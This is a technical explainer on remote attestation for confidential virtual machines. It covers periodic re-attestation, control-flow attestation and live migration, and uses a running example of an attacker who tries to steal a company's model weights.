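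*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes a system in which several organisations that do not trust each other agree on a manifest listing every component, data set and permitted output. An agent in the VM accepts one manifest and rejects any later one until the VM restarts. Each organisation verifies the signed manifest before sending any data, and the agent rejects components that request access the manifest does not grant.

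Mistakes are more disruptive when a system refuses to run unapproved code than when it only records it. If the company forgets to approve a new library, a recording system raises a false alarm, while a refusing system stops the model server. Refusal also makes urgent fixes harder. To repair the bug in the serving program on day 10, the company would need a new signed policy under PS-UIE, or a new VM if the program is on a read-only disk.

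Signed policy updates also move some of the trust to whoever holds the signing key, since that person can approve any program at any time. PS-UIE logs each policy change as well as each decision, so customers can at least see whether the rules have changed.

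## Repeating attestation while a workload runs

Re-attestation means asking a running workload for new evidence after it has passed its first check. A log of loaded code helps the company only if somebody keeps requesting it. What the VM records between checks usually matters more than how often the checks happen.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the company checks its VM every ten minutes, and the VM keeps a log of the code it loads, with the register in a virtual TPM that the attacker cannot rewrite. Each round then has four steps:

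1. The verifier sends a new nonce.
2. The VM returns a hardware report, the log and a signed copy of the register, with the nonce in both signatures.
3. The verifier judges this evidence under its current policy and with current vendor data. It also checks that the VM's identifier is the one from day 0.
4. If the VM passes, the company renews its access, for example with a token that outlasts the next round by a few minutes. If it fails, the company lets the token run out.

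Withdrawal doesn't have to be total. Birkholz and colleagues also mention reducing a failed system's privileges or flagging it for repair.

| Event | What the next round shows |
|---|---|
| Day 9: the attacker takes over the serving program in memory | Nothing |
| Day 9: she starts her tool from the disk | A new digest in the log |
| Day 25: the vendor data marks the firmware as outdated | The same version numbers, but a different verdict |
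| Day 26: the host installs the fix | A higher current version |
| Any day | The launch measurement of day 0 |

On day 25 the verdict changes only because of a change on the verifier's side. The first row is the serious gap, because repeating attestation, however often, cannot reveal a compromise that changes no measurement. Repetition also doesn't help against the attacks described earlier that falsify the report itself.

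### The chance of catching a short-lived change

Some changes are visible only while they last. The attacker might open a firewall rule, send data out and close the rule again. Let d be the duration of such a change and T the average time between checks. If the checks come at regular intervals, and she doesn't know when, the chance that one falls within the change is

d / T, up to 100%

If the checks come at random times with the same average interval, the chance is

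1 − exp(−d / T)

If a change lasts two minutes and the interval between checks is ten minutes, a regular schedule has a 2/10, or 20%, chance of a check during the change. A random schedule with the same average interval makes an average of 0.2 checks during the change. The chance of no check is exp(−0.2), or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%.

| Duration of the change | Regular checks, times unknown to the attacker | Random checks | Regular checks, times known to the attacker |
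|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 39% | 0% |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| 20 minutes | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Random checks sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps, so they are less likely than regular checks to catch an attacker who doesn't know when checks happen. But an attacker in the VM who watches a few regular checks can predict the next one and fit an eight-minute change between two of them. Random checks would still have a 55% chance of catching that change, and an 86% chance of catching at least one of ten separate two-minute changes.

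Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, suggest a compromise for small embedded devices. The device draws the interval between checks from a pseudo-random generator seeded with its secret key, and keeps it between a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound guarantees that a check catches any change lasting longer than that bound. The lower bound helps malware that detects a check, because the next check can't come until at least that much time has passed. The device also has to hide its timer from other software, or the malware could read the time of the next check.

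A secret schedule is not enough if the attacker sees each request before the measurement begins. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* points out that malware can erase itself when a request arrives, even if it could not predict the request. In the running example, the nonce reaches the VM through software the attacker has controlled since day 9. If she needs one second to close the firewall rule and the verifier allows five seconds for the reply, her chance of being caught is zero under every schedule in the table. The company needs either a measurement that starts without her knowledge or a record she cannot undo.

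### What an append-only log adds

An append-only log provides such a record. The attacker's tool may run for two minutes, but its digest stays in the register until the VM restarts. In the formula, d is then the remaining 31 days of the VM's run. Any check during that time finds the digest, and the interval between checks determines only how soon it is found.

A restart empties the register, so the attacker could try to restart the VM before the next check. But the check would reveal the restart because AMD's firmware gives the new VM a different identifier.

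Repeated checks also help date the entries in a log, which has no timestamps. If the register matches a log without the tool at 12:00 and a log with the tool at 12:10, the tool first started between those times, by the verifier's clock. The company can then work out which customers' requests the tool could have read since it started.

However, Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that the log kept by IMA, the Linux kernel's measurement system, cannot guarantee a file's current state. The log helps with the firewall rule only if the VM records each change to the rule as an event.

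To save work, a verifier can check only the entries added since the last round. Wang questioned the advice in IMA's documentation that entries need not be checked again once they have passed. A policy change is one good reason to recheck them. Suppose the company finds the bug in its serving program on day 10 and removes that program's digest from the approved list. The digest entered the log on day 0, so a verifier that reads only new entries will keep passing the VM.

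### Self-measurement and RATA

Small devices often have no such log, so researchers have looked for other ways to cover the time between checks. In *ERASMUS*, the device measures itself on a schedule, and the verifier collects the results later. Each result contains the time, a hash of the device's memory and an authentication code over both. Protected code computes the authentication code with a secret key, so malware cannot forge a clean result. Malware can delete results, but the verifier then detects a gap in the sequence and treats it as a sign of infection.

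This design separates two intervals that an ordinary check combines. The time between measurements determines the chance of catching a short infection, and the time between collections determines how long the verifier waits to receive the result. A device that measures itself every ten minutes and reports once a day has to store 144 results. It has a 20% chance of recording a two-minute infection, and the verifier may not receive that record until almost a day later.

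The clock has to be safe from malware too. Otherwise, as Carpent and colleagues describe, malware could delete a result that reveals it, set the clock back and remove itself. The device would then produce a clean result with the same timestamp as the deleted one.

Measuring is also slow. Measuring 10 kilobytes of memory takes about seven seconds on an 8 MHz device, which may be unable to do its main job during that time. On a 1 GHz board with 10 megabytes, a measurement took 286 milliseconds, while handing over stored results took 0.015 milliseconds. Carpent and colleagues therefore consider letting a device postpone a measurement when it has urgent work. Malware could abuse this by claiming that every measurement came at a bad moment, so the verifier needs an independent reason to believe the claim.

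More frequent measurements soon become unaffordable. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* works through an example in which the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself. Measuring 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles. To catch this malware every time, the device may spend fewer than a million cycles on other work between two measurements:

share left for the application < 1 / (1 + 3.6) = 21.7%

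The device would spend almost four fifths of its time checking itself, and faster malware would make this worse.

The paper's own design, RATA, avoids the problem by adding a small circuit that monitors every write to the device's program memory. When a write occurs, the circuit stores the time in a location that no software can change, and the attestation covers that location. If malware installs itself and later restores the original program, the hash is correct again but the stored time is too recent, so the verifier can detect the change regardless of the interval between checks.

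One version of RATA works without a clock. After a change to the program, the circuit stores the nonce from the next authenticated request. If the verifier recognizes the nonce in a later reply as one from an earlier check, the program has not changed since that check. The verifier learns that a change happened between two checks, but not exactly when. The requests need authentication because malware could otherwise submit an old nonce and make a recent change look old.

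Both versions add less than 5% to the logic and registers of an unmodified processor. They can save time, because a device whose program has not changed can attest the 32-byte record instead of all its program memory, which is about ten times faster for 4 kilobytes of program memory.

RATA depends on devices that keep programs and data in separate memory and cannot execute data, which makes a write to program memory rare and meaningful. Servers differ because their operating systems load code into ordinary memory all the time. RATA also ignores changes to data, so it would miss an attacker who misuses the existing program without altering it.

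A successor, TRAIN, deals with the gaps between checks on different devices. In an example from *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and colleagues, 2025), device A passes its check, but malware infects it before device B passes. The verifier then wrongly concludes that both are healthy. TRAIN makes all devices measure themselves at nearly the same time. In a chain of 10,000 devices that each take a millisecond to pass on the request, the measurements would normally spread over ten seconds. With timers that drift by 100 parts per million, TRAIN reduces this to about a millisecond. Within each device, it relies on RATA or on a related design that blocks unauthorised changes to the program.

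For phones and other devices with Arm chips, *PDRIMA* remeasures long-running components of a TEE after a set interval. It hashes the memory that should never change, which can reveal code altered after loading, and blocks the component or raises an alert if the hash is wrong. The check appears to run when the component next receives a call, so an idle component could go unchecked for longer than the interval.

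### Keylime

Keylime runs the loop with physical or virtual TPMs. IBM deployed it in its cloud in 2021, according to an MIT News report listed in Keylime's *Additional Reading*. Keylime has no specific support for TEEs yet, so the company in the example would need its own code to link the virtual TPM to AMD's hardware report.

In Keylime's standard mode, the verifier contacts an agent on each machine every two seconds. Keylime's *Configuration* shows that the verifier evaluates the boot log only once by default, which makes sense because the record of a completed boot shouldn't change.

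In an experimental mode for machines that the verifier cannot reach, the agent contacts the verifier instead. According to Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation*, the agent asks for a nonce, submits the signed evidence and receives the number of seconds to wait before the next round. But the attacker from day 9 controls the agent, so she can decide when it asks.

The attacker can also hold evidence back, because the nonce stays valid for 30 minutes by default. If the company sets the interval to ten minutes, the agent can stay silent for 50 minutes before the verifier stops waiting. The attacker can request a nonce, have the TPM sign the log while it is still clean, start her tool and submit the evidence 29 minutes later. The next round will reveal the tool, but she will have gained half an hour. A company that changes the interval should therefore shorten the nonce's lifetime too.

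### Identities, GPUs and open connections

Other servers need a simple way to act on the verifier's result. One option is to give each workload a short-lived certificate and renew it only after a new check. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) describes a certificate service that refuses machines whose measurements are wrong. If every connection in the network requires a certificate, those machines can't connect to anything else. But Wisehart checks only the boot and leaves later attacks to monitoring software. For the certificate to be evidence of the workload's state on day 9, the company would have to check the runtime log at each renewal.

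Keylime's experimental mode does something similar on a small scale. The token that lets an agent talk to the verifier lasts 180 seconds, and by default a successful attestation extends it.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a network that runs confidential VMs on machines whose owners it does not trust. About every 72 minutes, each VM collects a signed report that its GPUs are genuine NVIDIA hardware in confidential mode with memory encryption on. The report would reveal a GPU that someone had replaced or left in the wrong mode, but it does not identify the program the GPU is running.

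A repeated check can also pass while the customer is connected to the attacker's machine instead of the genuine VM. Many systems attest a long-lived key that the server uses for all its encrypted connections. If the attacker copies that key on day 9, she can pose as the server from her own machine and read customers' requests. Whenever a customer asks for new evidence, she gets it from the genuine VM, and it matches because the key is the same. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of relay.

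TLSLatch attests the temporary key that the server creates for each connection. The customer's machine holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. For small requests, this took 57% to 66% less time than sending the encrypted connection through a second, attested one. The check happens once per connection, so the evidence ages for as long as the connection stays open.

### How fast access ends

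Suppose the VM passes a round at 12:00 and receives a token that lasts 12 minutes. The attacker starts her tool a second later. The next round, at 12:10, detects the tool, and the VM's access ends when the token expires at 12:12. The company can end access sooner by telling every relying party to stop accepting the token.

Keylime's verifier can send such revocation messages when a machine fails attestation. They cut off access faster than token expiry does, but a relying party that misses the message keeps granting access. With short-lived tokens, a VM that doesn't receive a renewal loses access automatically, even if the message was only lost, so the two methods work well together.

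Both may be too slow to protect the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, the attacker can copy a 200-gigabyte model in 160 seconds, so she would finish before 12:03. With a ten-minute loop, the company would learn of the theft but not prevent it. With checks every two seconds and a way to cut the VM's network connection at once, she might copy only a few gigabytes.

### When the answers stop

A missing reply is harder to interpret than a bad one. The verifier may be down, the network may be faulty, the attacker may have stopped the agent from replying, or the host may be blocking attestation traffic while letting customers' requests through. If the company keeps renewing access whenever replies are missing, the host can turn off the checks at any time. But if it cuts access at the first missed reply, a fault in one verifier can stop all of the company's model servers.

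Keylime's two modes differ a great deal here. In the standard mode, the verifier retries five times with growing pauses and allows up to 60 seconds per request. If the pauses double from 2 seconds and every request runs to its limit, it waits

6 × 60 + (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 422 seconds

or about seven minutes, before the last attempt fails. In the experimental mode, it waits five intervals, which is ten seconds by default. After that it refuses the agent's evidence until the agent registers again or an administrator reactivates it. Ten seconds seems too short for a service that runs over the public internet.

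Some devices enforce the deadline themselves. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a reboot if fresh attestation results stop arriving. They intend it to counter malware that blocks updates by preventing a reboot. It would be a poor fit for the model server because an hour-long verifier outage would restart the whole fleet.

A limited grace period is probably best for the company. During that period, the VM could keep serving customers with its existing keys but receive no new ones. Running several verifiers in different places makes long gaps in attestation rarer, so the company can use a shorter grace period.

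False alarms deserve as much attention as missed compromises. Keylime counts making a healthy machine fail attestation as a successful attack, because other systems that act on the result could then fail too. If a failed check triggers an automatic cut-off, anyone who can cause the failure can shut the service down.

### The load of frequent checks

All VMs on an AMD server share one Secure Processor, so frequent requests for hardware reports compete for its time. Galanou and colleagues measured 5.3 milliseconds for a report. If the Secure Processor were busy for all of that, 100 VMs each requesting a report every two seconds would occupy it for about a quarter of the time. This is a rough estimate, since part of the 5.3 milliseconds may be spent in other software, and neither AMD nor Intel seems to publish a limit on how often VMs can request reports.

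Industrial controllers face the same problem with slower hardware. An earlier study of these small computers found that quantum-resistant signing took 88% to 99% of each attestation. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the signatures with authentication codes, which take less computation, and signs only at checkpoints, each covering a batch of reports. On a test network of Raspberry Pi computers, this reduced the central controller's load by a factor of 90. When the controller also had to save each report permanently, the factor was 878.

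This saving weakens the evidence because the controller holds the same key as the device, so an outsider cannot tell from an authentication code which of them wrote a report. Das and colleagues solve this with a second code, whose key the device reveals only after the checkpoint has fixed the reports. Outsiders therefore cannot verify a report's origin until after the checkpoint. A longer checkpoint interval also delays the discovery of missing reports.

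A confidential VM can divide the work in a similar way. The virtual TPM can sign the log every minute without involving the Secure Processor, and the company can request a hardware report once an hour. The company then learns of new code within a minute and of firmware changes within an hour. The longer delay is reasonable because firmware changes less often.

A network monitor can also trigger checks. In *MADEA* (2025), a device compares its running processes with those of a healthy device only when the monitor sends a request. This avoids most of the work of checking, but an attacker whose traffic looks normal never triggers a check.

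### Uses of the word "continuous"

Keylime describes its verifier as "continuously" pulling data from agents, and Targon calls its checks "continuous re-attestation". Both systems actually check at intervals, Keylime every two seconds and Targon every 72 minutes. *ESAU* (2026), a proposal for large networks of small devices, found no practical standard for the interval in earlier research. It judged Keylime's interval too hard to meet at that scale and chose 30 to 60 minutes.

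| System | Interval | Chance that a regular check falls within a two-minute change |
|---|---|---|
| Keylime, default | 2 seconds | 100% |
| *ESAU* | 30 to 60 minutes | 3% to 7% |
| Targon | About 72 minutes | 3% |

These chances apply to changes that leave no lasting record. With an append-only log, a two-minute program load would appear at the next check in all three cases, up to 72 minutes later.

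A few mechanisms are literally continuous. RATA's circuit monitors every write to program memory, and the monitor built by Mao and Chang checks each piece of code before the VM may execute it. The verifier still receives reports at intervals, but the protection continues between reports for the events it covers.

How often a check runs also doesn't determine how much of the system it covers. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* distinguishes four levels of attestation for confidential VMs. Level two covers the platform's firmware, and only level four extends to system services and applications. A provider could repeat a level-two check every second and still have no evidence about the serving program.

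## Attesting control flow and runtime data

On day 9, the attacker takes over the serving program with a crafted request that changes no file, so code hashes do not reveal the takeover. Control-flow attestation instead records the order in which a program's instructions run, and a verifier compares that order with the orders the program allows.

### Correct code in the wrong order

When a program calls a function, it usually stores a return address in memory, which is where execution continues afterwards. If the function copies a request into memory without checking its length, a long request can overwrite that address. Modern systems don't execute data as code, so instead of sending her own instructions, an attacker can redirect the program to instructions it already contains. In return-oriented programming, she supplies a series of return addresses, each pointing to a short piece of approved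 code, and the pieces together do what she wants.

The attacker can also change data without changing any addresses. If she overwrites the variable that records whether a customer has permission, the program takes a legitimate branch that it should not take for that customer.

### The running hash in C-FLAT

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation for small devices that run a single program. They divide the program into blocks, each ending in a branch, and draw up a graph of the permitted jumps between them. Attestation then has five steps:

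1. The verifier computes the hashes of the permitted paths in advance.
2. It sends the device a nonce and names the part of the program to attest.
3. The program runs. At every branch, added instructions call a measurement engine, which includes the block just executed in a running hash.
4. At the end, the engine signs the hash together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the hash among the valid ones.

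The engine starts from zero and extends the hash with each block, just as a VM extends its measurement register with each file. The engine runs in TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors, so an attacker who takes over the program can't rewrite the hash.

Suppose the model server answers a request with five blocks of code. A checks whether the customer may use private files. B opens the private files if the answer is yes, and C opens public files if it is no. D generates one word and repeats until the answer is complete, and E sends the answer. With H as the hash function, the final hash for a two-word answer from private files is

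H(H(H(H(H(0, A), B), D), D), E)

The only other valid hash for a two-word answer has C instead of B. The following table shows what the verifier would see for a customer without permission.

| What the attacker does | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, C, D, D, E | Valid hash |
| Overwrites a return address so that C continues at B | A, C, B, D, D, E | Unknown hash |
| Changes the stored permission from "no" to "yes" | A, B, D, D, E | Valid hash, but the wrong one for this customer |
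| Changes the file name that C uses to that of a private file | A, C, D, D, E | Valid hash, and the expected one |

The verifier can detect the changed permission only if it knows that this customer should have been refused. That is feasible for a device that acts on the verifier's own commands. But requests to a confidential VM come from customers, and to predict the path of each request, the verifier would need to see much of what the VM is meant to keep secret.

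The changed file name leaves no trace. Abera and colleagues exclude such pure data attacks. In their example, the attacker changes a pointer so that it points to a private key, and the program follows its normal path and sends the key over the network.

### Loops and long runs

If answers can have 1 to 1,000 words, the example has 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 valid hashes. The number grows much faster if the loop contains a branch of its own. Suppose D takes one route for ordinary words and another for numbers. An answer of n words can then take 2ⁿ routes through the loop. Even with a limit of 20 words, the number of valid hashes is

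2 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰) = 4,194,300

C-FLAT avoids this by treating a loop as a separate small program. The engine saves the main hash, computes a new hash from zero for each distinct route through the loop, and counts how often the program takes that route. After the loop, it continues the main hash from the saved value. The example then has only two main hashes and two loop hashes, whatever the length of the answer. The verifier learns that the answer contained, say, twelve ordinary words and eight numbers, but not their order.

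Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the 13,000-instruction control program of a medical syringe pump. The dose depends on how many times one loop runs, so the verifier could use the loop counts to detect an attack that changed the dose. Reports were at most 1,527 bytes long. Attestation added 1.2 seconds of computing to a dose of half a millilitre. A pump may take an hour to deliver that dose, which leaves idle time for the extra computing that a model server does not have.

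### Other ways to record the path

Most of C-FLAT's overhead comes from the measurement engine, which runs on the same processor as the program. *LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) moves this work to a dedicated circuit that monitors the processor's branches. The program needs no added instructions, and it did not slow down in simulations with code from the syringe pump and other devices. The circuit added about 20% to the logic of a small RISC-V chip. The circuit's memory limits it to tracking three levels of nested loops and 16 branches per route through a loop.

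*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) kept the added instructions but attested only single operations, such as one movement of a robot arm. It records the direction of each conditional branch as one bit and combines these bits with a hash. The verifier can then follow the program step by step without a list of every valid hash, and can reconstruct an attack afterwards.

OAT also checks some data. Whenever the program writes a critical variable, OAT records the value and checks at the next read that it has not changed. In the example, OAT would detect the changed permission, and it would detect the changed file name if the developer had marked the file name as critical. On five embedded programs, OAT slowed execution by 2.7% on average.

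That figure depends on attesting short operations. In *Whole-Program Control-Flow Path Attestation*, Yadav and Ganapathy (2023) applied both methods to 15 complete test programs for embedded devices. Under OAT's method, a program that normally takes 15 seconds would switch into TrustZone 880 million times. They measured 190 microseconds per switch on a Raspberry Pi 3, so the switches alone would take about 46 hours. They estimate a slowdown of more than 1,000 times for most of the programs.

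BLAST records the program's execution path in a log in the program's memory and enters TrustZone only when half of the log is full. Extra checks stop the program from overwriting the log. BLAST also numbers each loop-free route through a function, so it can often record one number where OAT records several branches. The average slowdown was 67% with a second processor core to hash the log, and 175% without one.

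| System | What records the path | What the verifier receives | Data covered | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-FLAT | Added instructions at every branch | A hash and loop counts | Only changes that alter the path | 1.2 seconds per half-millilitre dose |
| LO-FAT | A dedicated circuit | A hash and loop details | Only changes that alter the path | No slowdown in simulation; about 20% more logic |
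| OAT | Added instructions in chosen operations | Branch directions and a hash | Critical variables | 2.7% on average |
| BLAST | Added instructions in the whole program | A hash, and a compressed log if needed | Only changes that alter the path | 67% on average, with a second core |

*Enola* (2025) lists the volume of data to transmit as a significant problem for all four systems. BLAST's results suggest that this volume depends on the program. The log of a matrix multiplication shrank from 1.48 gigabytes to 370 bytes because the program repeats the same steps. The log of a program that searches file archives started smaller, at 185 megabytes, but shrank only to 258 kilobytes.

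Processors can also record branches themselves. Intel Processor Trace, a debugging feature, omits every jump that can be worked out from the program's code, so Dessouky and colleagues rejected it for direct use in attestation. The omission seems manageable, since the verifier has the code and can fill in the missing jumps. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites systems based on this feature and its Arm equivalent with overheads below 5%. This makes processor tracing the most promising option for a server's main processor, although the verifier still has to process the traces.

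### Blocking a bad jump or reporting it

Control-flow integrity stops a forbidden jump on the machine itself. Intel's version, CET, keeps a second, protected copy of each return address and raises an error if the two differ. If the attacker of day 9 relied on a false return address, she would crash the serving program instead of taking it over. With control-flow attestation alone, she could run her code until the verifier had received and checked the record, which may be too late to save the weights.

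In return, attestation gives the verifier a record of the path, which control-flow integrity does not produce. Control-flow integrity also allows the branch to the private files even if the attacker has changed the permission. The two methods can work together, but a company that has to choose should probably start with control-flow integrity, because processors already support it and the launch measurement can cover the software that switches it on.

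An attacker may also prevent a device from sending its record. *ACFA* (2023) adds hardware to a small microcontroller. This hardware interrupts the program to attest its log and guarantees a repair step after the verifier finds a compromise. *TRACES* (2024) aims to deliver the record reliably on existing microcontrollers, without custom hardware. Neither guarantee would hold for a confidential VM, because the host can block the VM's network traffic or switch the VM off.

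### Performance counters in a TEE

*HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) adds control-flow attestation to Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors. One enclave runs the program and a second checks it. Whenever the program tries to communicate externally, Keystone's trusted monitor blocks the shared memory until the second enclave has approved the program's control-flow path. An attacker can briefly take over the program but can't send out what they find, except through side channels, which are outside the design's scope.

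The monitor doesn't record branches. It reads the processor's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions, branches and memory reads. The researchers worked out how much each block of code adds to each counter. The checking enclave then looks for a permitted path between two measurement points that produces the observed totals:

observed totals = totals of a path without loops + Σ (repetitions of a loop × totals of that loop)

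When a program has many loops, legitimate repetitions can account for almost any total. Suppose the monitor counts only instructions, and one loop adds 5 per repetition and another adds 7. Together they can produce every surplus of 24 or more, so an attacker who executes 30 extra instructions would pass the check.

The test results show the same problem. Pott and colleagues removed, replaced or inserted single blocks in the recorded path of a small cryptographic program. The detection rates below give longer stretches of the program more weight.

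| Setup | Altered paths detected | Run time of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 counters, 30 stretches of code | About 0% | 2.3 times normal |
| 17 simulated counters, 30 stretches | 0% to 13% | Not measured |
| 17 simulated counters, 102,619 stretches | Almost 100% | 14.4 times normal |

The last setup also needed 23 minutes on a separate server to verify a run that normally takes 0.81 seconds. Most of the stretches were identical, so Pott and colleagues estimate that reusing earlier results would cut the time to about 70 seconds. The prototype did not yet perform the check inside the second enclave. The board can read only three counters at once, so the good detection rates depend on hardware the researchers did not have.

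They are confident that the design could work on Intel TDX, where the TDX module would take the monitor's role. But only Intel can change that module, so neither the company nor its cloud provider could add the feature.

The record needs protection because the path a program takes can reveal the secrets it processes. Pott and colleagues therefore let only the approved checking enclave read the counters. A company that sent full logs to an outside verifier would have to treat them as confidential customer data.

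### GPU kernels

A model server does most of its work on GPUs, in programs called kernels. WarpGuard, built by Lindenmeier and colleagues at NVIDIA and two universities, is the first system to attest the control flow of a CPU and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads, but it executes them in groups of 32 that normally follow the same path. WarpGuard therefore writes one record per group, or one for each part of a group when its threads take different branches.

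It also records each kernel launch, with a hash of the kernel and the number of threads. Without this record, an attacker could make the main program launch a different approved kernel, such as one that detects fewer obstacles for a robot. Each processor would then follow a valid path, but the combined result would be wrong.

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a memory bug on the GPU redirects a function's return, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. They measured the slowdown on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Recording every block made eight AI models 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only function entries reduced the slowdown to 1.9 to 6.9 times, though it can miss a diversion within a function. They call the overheads moderate, which may be fair for a robot with spare capacity. But even if it recorded only function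 entries, a cloud provider would need roughly two to seven times as many GPUs for the same traffic.

WarpGuard's prototype collects the CPU's execution path but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the policy. The records are stored in GPU memory, where a hijacked kernel could overwrite them before the CPU collects them. WarpGuard can't cover kernels that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running, because the verifier has no graph for them in advance.

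For AI models, the execution path also carries little information about the result. A matrix multiplication typically follows the same path whatever numbers it multiplies, so an attacker could alter the weights in memory without changing the control flow. OAT's value checks could in principle detect this, but they would have to run every time the model reads any of its billions of weights. Another approach is to recompute a sample of the results.

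### From one program to a whole VM

*ReCFA* (2021) names ScaRR (2019) as the first control-flow attestation designed for complex systems. Researchers have since attested ordinary server software, including the nginx web server, with an average slowdown below 3%. Control-flow attestation is therefore feasible for single large programs, but no one appears to have published a demonstration for a whole confidential VM under SEV-SNP or TDX.

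| Part of the model server | Closest demonstration | What nobody appears to have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | nginx on an ordinary system; a small program in Keystone | A server program in a confidential VM |
| Operating system kernel | Small devices without an operating system | The kernel of a running VM |
| Code generated at run time | None | Any complete method |
| GPU kernels | Fixed kernels on a Jetson | A data-centre GPU, with or without its confidential mode |
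| 40 days of operation | Test runs of seconds or minutes | A record of a long run that a verifier has checked |

The kernel's control flow is hard to attest because interrupts can divert it at almost any instruction and many threads run at once. BLAST's prototype handles only one thread. It also relies on the operating system not to alter the log, or the saved position in it, during an interrupt. A monitor at the VM's most privileged level, like the one Mao and Chang built to check code before it runs, could protect the log from the kernel. But calling that monitor at every branch would add the same overhead that made C-FLAT and OAT impractical for whole programs.

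Long runs also produce large logs. BLAST's matrix multiplication wrote its 1.48 gigabytes in 44 seconds. At that rate, a single thread would write more than 100 terabytes in 40 days. The VM could compress the log or keep only a hash of it. But with only a hash, the verifier would need the exact path in advance, which is unrealistic for 40 days of customers' requests.

The company could instead attest only the code that checks permissions and opens files, much as OAT attests single operations. This would keep overhead low and limit the number of valid paths. But Yadav and Ganapathy warn that a verifier can miss attacks on unattested code. The bug that lets the attacker in on day 9 could be in any code that handles a request.

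## Live migration, snapshots and restored state

Cloud operators often move running virtual machines between servers, for example to repair a server or balance load. A confidential VM keeps its launch measurement when the host moves it, but it then runs on a different processor with its own firmware and TCB status.

Suppose the host installs the fix for the firmware flaw on day 26, and the company re-attests its VM on day 27. On day 28 the host moves the VM to a machine that lacks the fix. The day 27 result still correctly describes the old machine, but the VM no longer runs there. A token the verifier issued just before the move also describes the old machine, and it can be used until it expires.

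The VM can't alert anyone to a migration because, under Intel's migration specification (2025), it takes no part in the process and isn't notified of it. Customers may not notice either. In a live migration, the VM keeps running for most of the transfer, and the final pause is usually short enough for network connections to survive. In a cold migration, the VM is paused throughout, which may break those connections.

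### How TDX moves a running VM

TDX relies on a migration service, a separate confidential VM that Intel calls a Migration TD, on each of the two machines. This service handles the keys that protect the moving VM, so it belongs to that VM's trusted computing base. A live migration has seven steps:

1. While building the VM, the host marks it as migratable and binds a migration service to it, or declares the hash of a service it will bind later. The VM's attestation report reflects this hash.
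2. When the host wants to move the VM, the migration services on the two machines typically check each other's quotes and open an encrypted connection. They compare the platforms with a migration policy, which may set minimum firmware versions.
3. The TDX module on each machine generates a random key. The local migration service reads the key and sends it to the other service, which hands it to the TDX module there.
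4. The source module encrypts the state that has been fixed since launch, including the launch measurement and the debug setting. The host carries it to the destination, where the TDX module imports it into an empty VM.
5. The host transfers encrypted memory pages while the VM keeps running. If the VM changes a page after its transfer, the host has to send that page again.
6. The host pauses the VM and transfers the remaining state, including the runtime measurement registers.
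7. The source module issues a start token, after which the VM can't run there. The destination module checks the token, and the VM resumes on the new machine once the host commits the import. Some memory pages may follow later.

The tokens ensure that only one copy of the VM runs. If the move fails after step 7 has begun, the source can restart the VM only with an abort token, in which the destination module confirms that it won't run its copy. Preventing a second copy also depends on the migration service. Intel warns that a service must never send the same key to two other services, because the host could then move one VM to two destinations.

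### AMD's migration agent

In AMD's earlier design, the Secure Processor enforced the migration policy itself and authenticated its counterpart on the destination machine. SEV-SNP gives this task to a migration agent. According to enclaive's *VM migration*, the agent is an SEV-SNP VM on the same machine. The host can associate a VM with one agent at launch, and the attestation report shows the association. One agent can serve many VMs, and it decides which machines they may move to.

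*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) modelled this interface mathematically and found that messages between a VM and the Secure Processor are not tied to a particular platform. The analysis describes several ways to exploit this weakness, including one that compromises the integrity of attestation reports. It also proposes small changes that would let third parties detect a move to a vulnerable platform.

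Software support for SEV-SNP migration is still incomplete. *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* (Gupta, 2024) presented Linux developers with several possible approaches and open challenges. In May 2026, Patra (2026) proposed that Linux block SEV-SNP VM migration even within one host, because the code did not yet transfer all the necessary state.

### Who sets the policy, and what the evidence shows

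TDX lets whoever writes the migration service decide what the service checks, and the host may be able to configure this migration policy. Intel expects the writer to record the configurable part of the policy in the service's runtime registers and to include those registers in the hash that the VM's report reflects. If the writer doesn't do this, the host can loosen the policy without changing the hash.

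| What the company wants to know | Evidence on TDX |
|---|---|
| Whether the host can move the VM | The migratable setting in the report |
| Which migration service and policy apply | The hash of the service, if the company knows the expected value |
| Which firmware the VM is running on now | The platform version in a new report |
| Whether the VM has moved since the last report | No dedicated field; a different platform identifier indicates a move |

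The last row relies on an identifier that depends on the hardware. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) therefore calls for the verifier to either learn of each migration or request attestation again. The TDX module counts how many times it has exported and imported a VM, but Intel doesn't list these counts among the additions to the report.

Intel does not require a VM to attest again after a move. It reasons that the first report already identifies the migration service and its policy, and so indirectly every machine that the policy allows. This is sound as long as the policy is up to date. But a policy that the company approved on day 0 can't account for a flaw announced on day 25, so on day 28 it would still admit the unpatched machine. The hash doesn't reveal the move either if both machines run the same migration service with the same policy,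 because the destination module recalculates the hash during import and gets the same result.

### Availability in 2026

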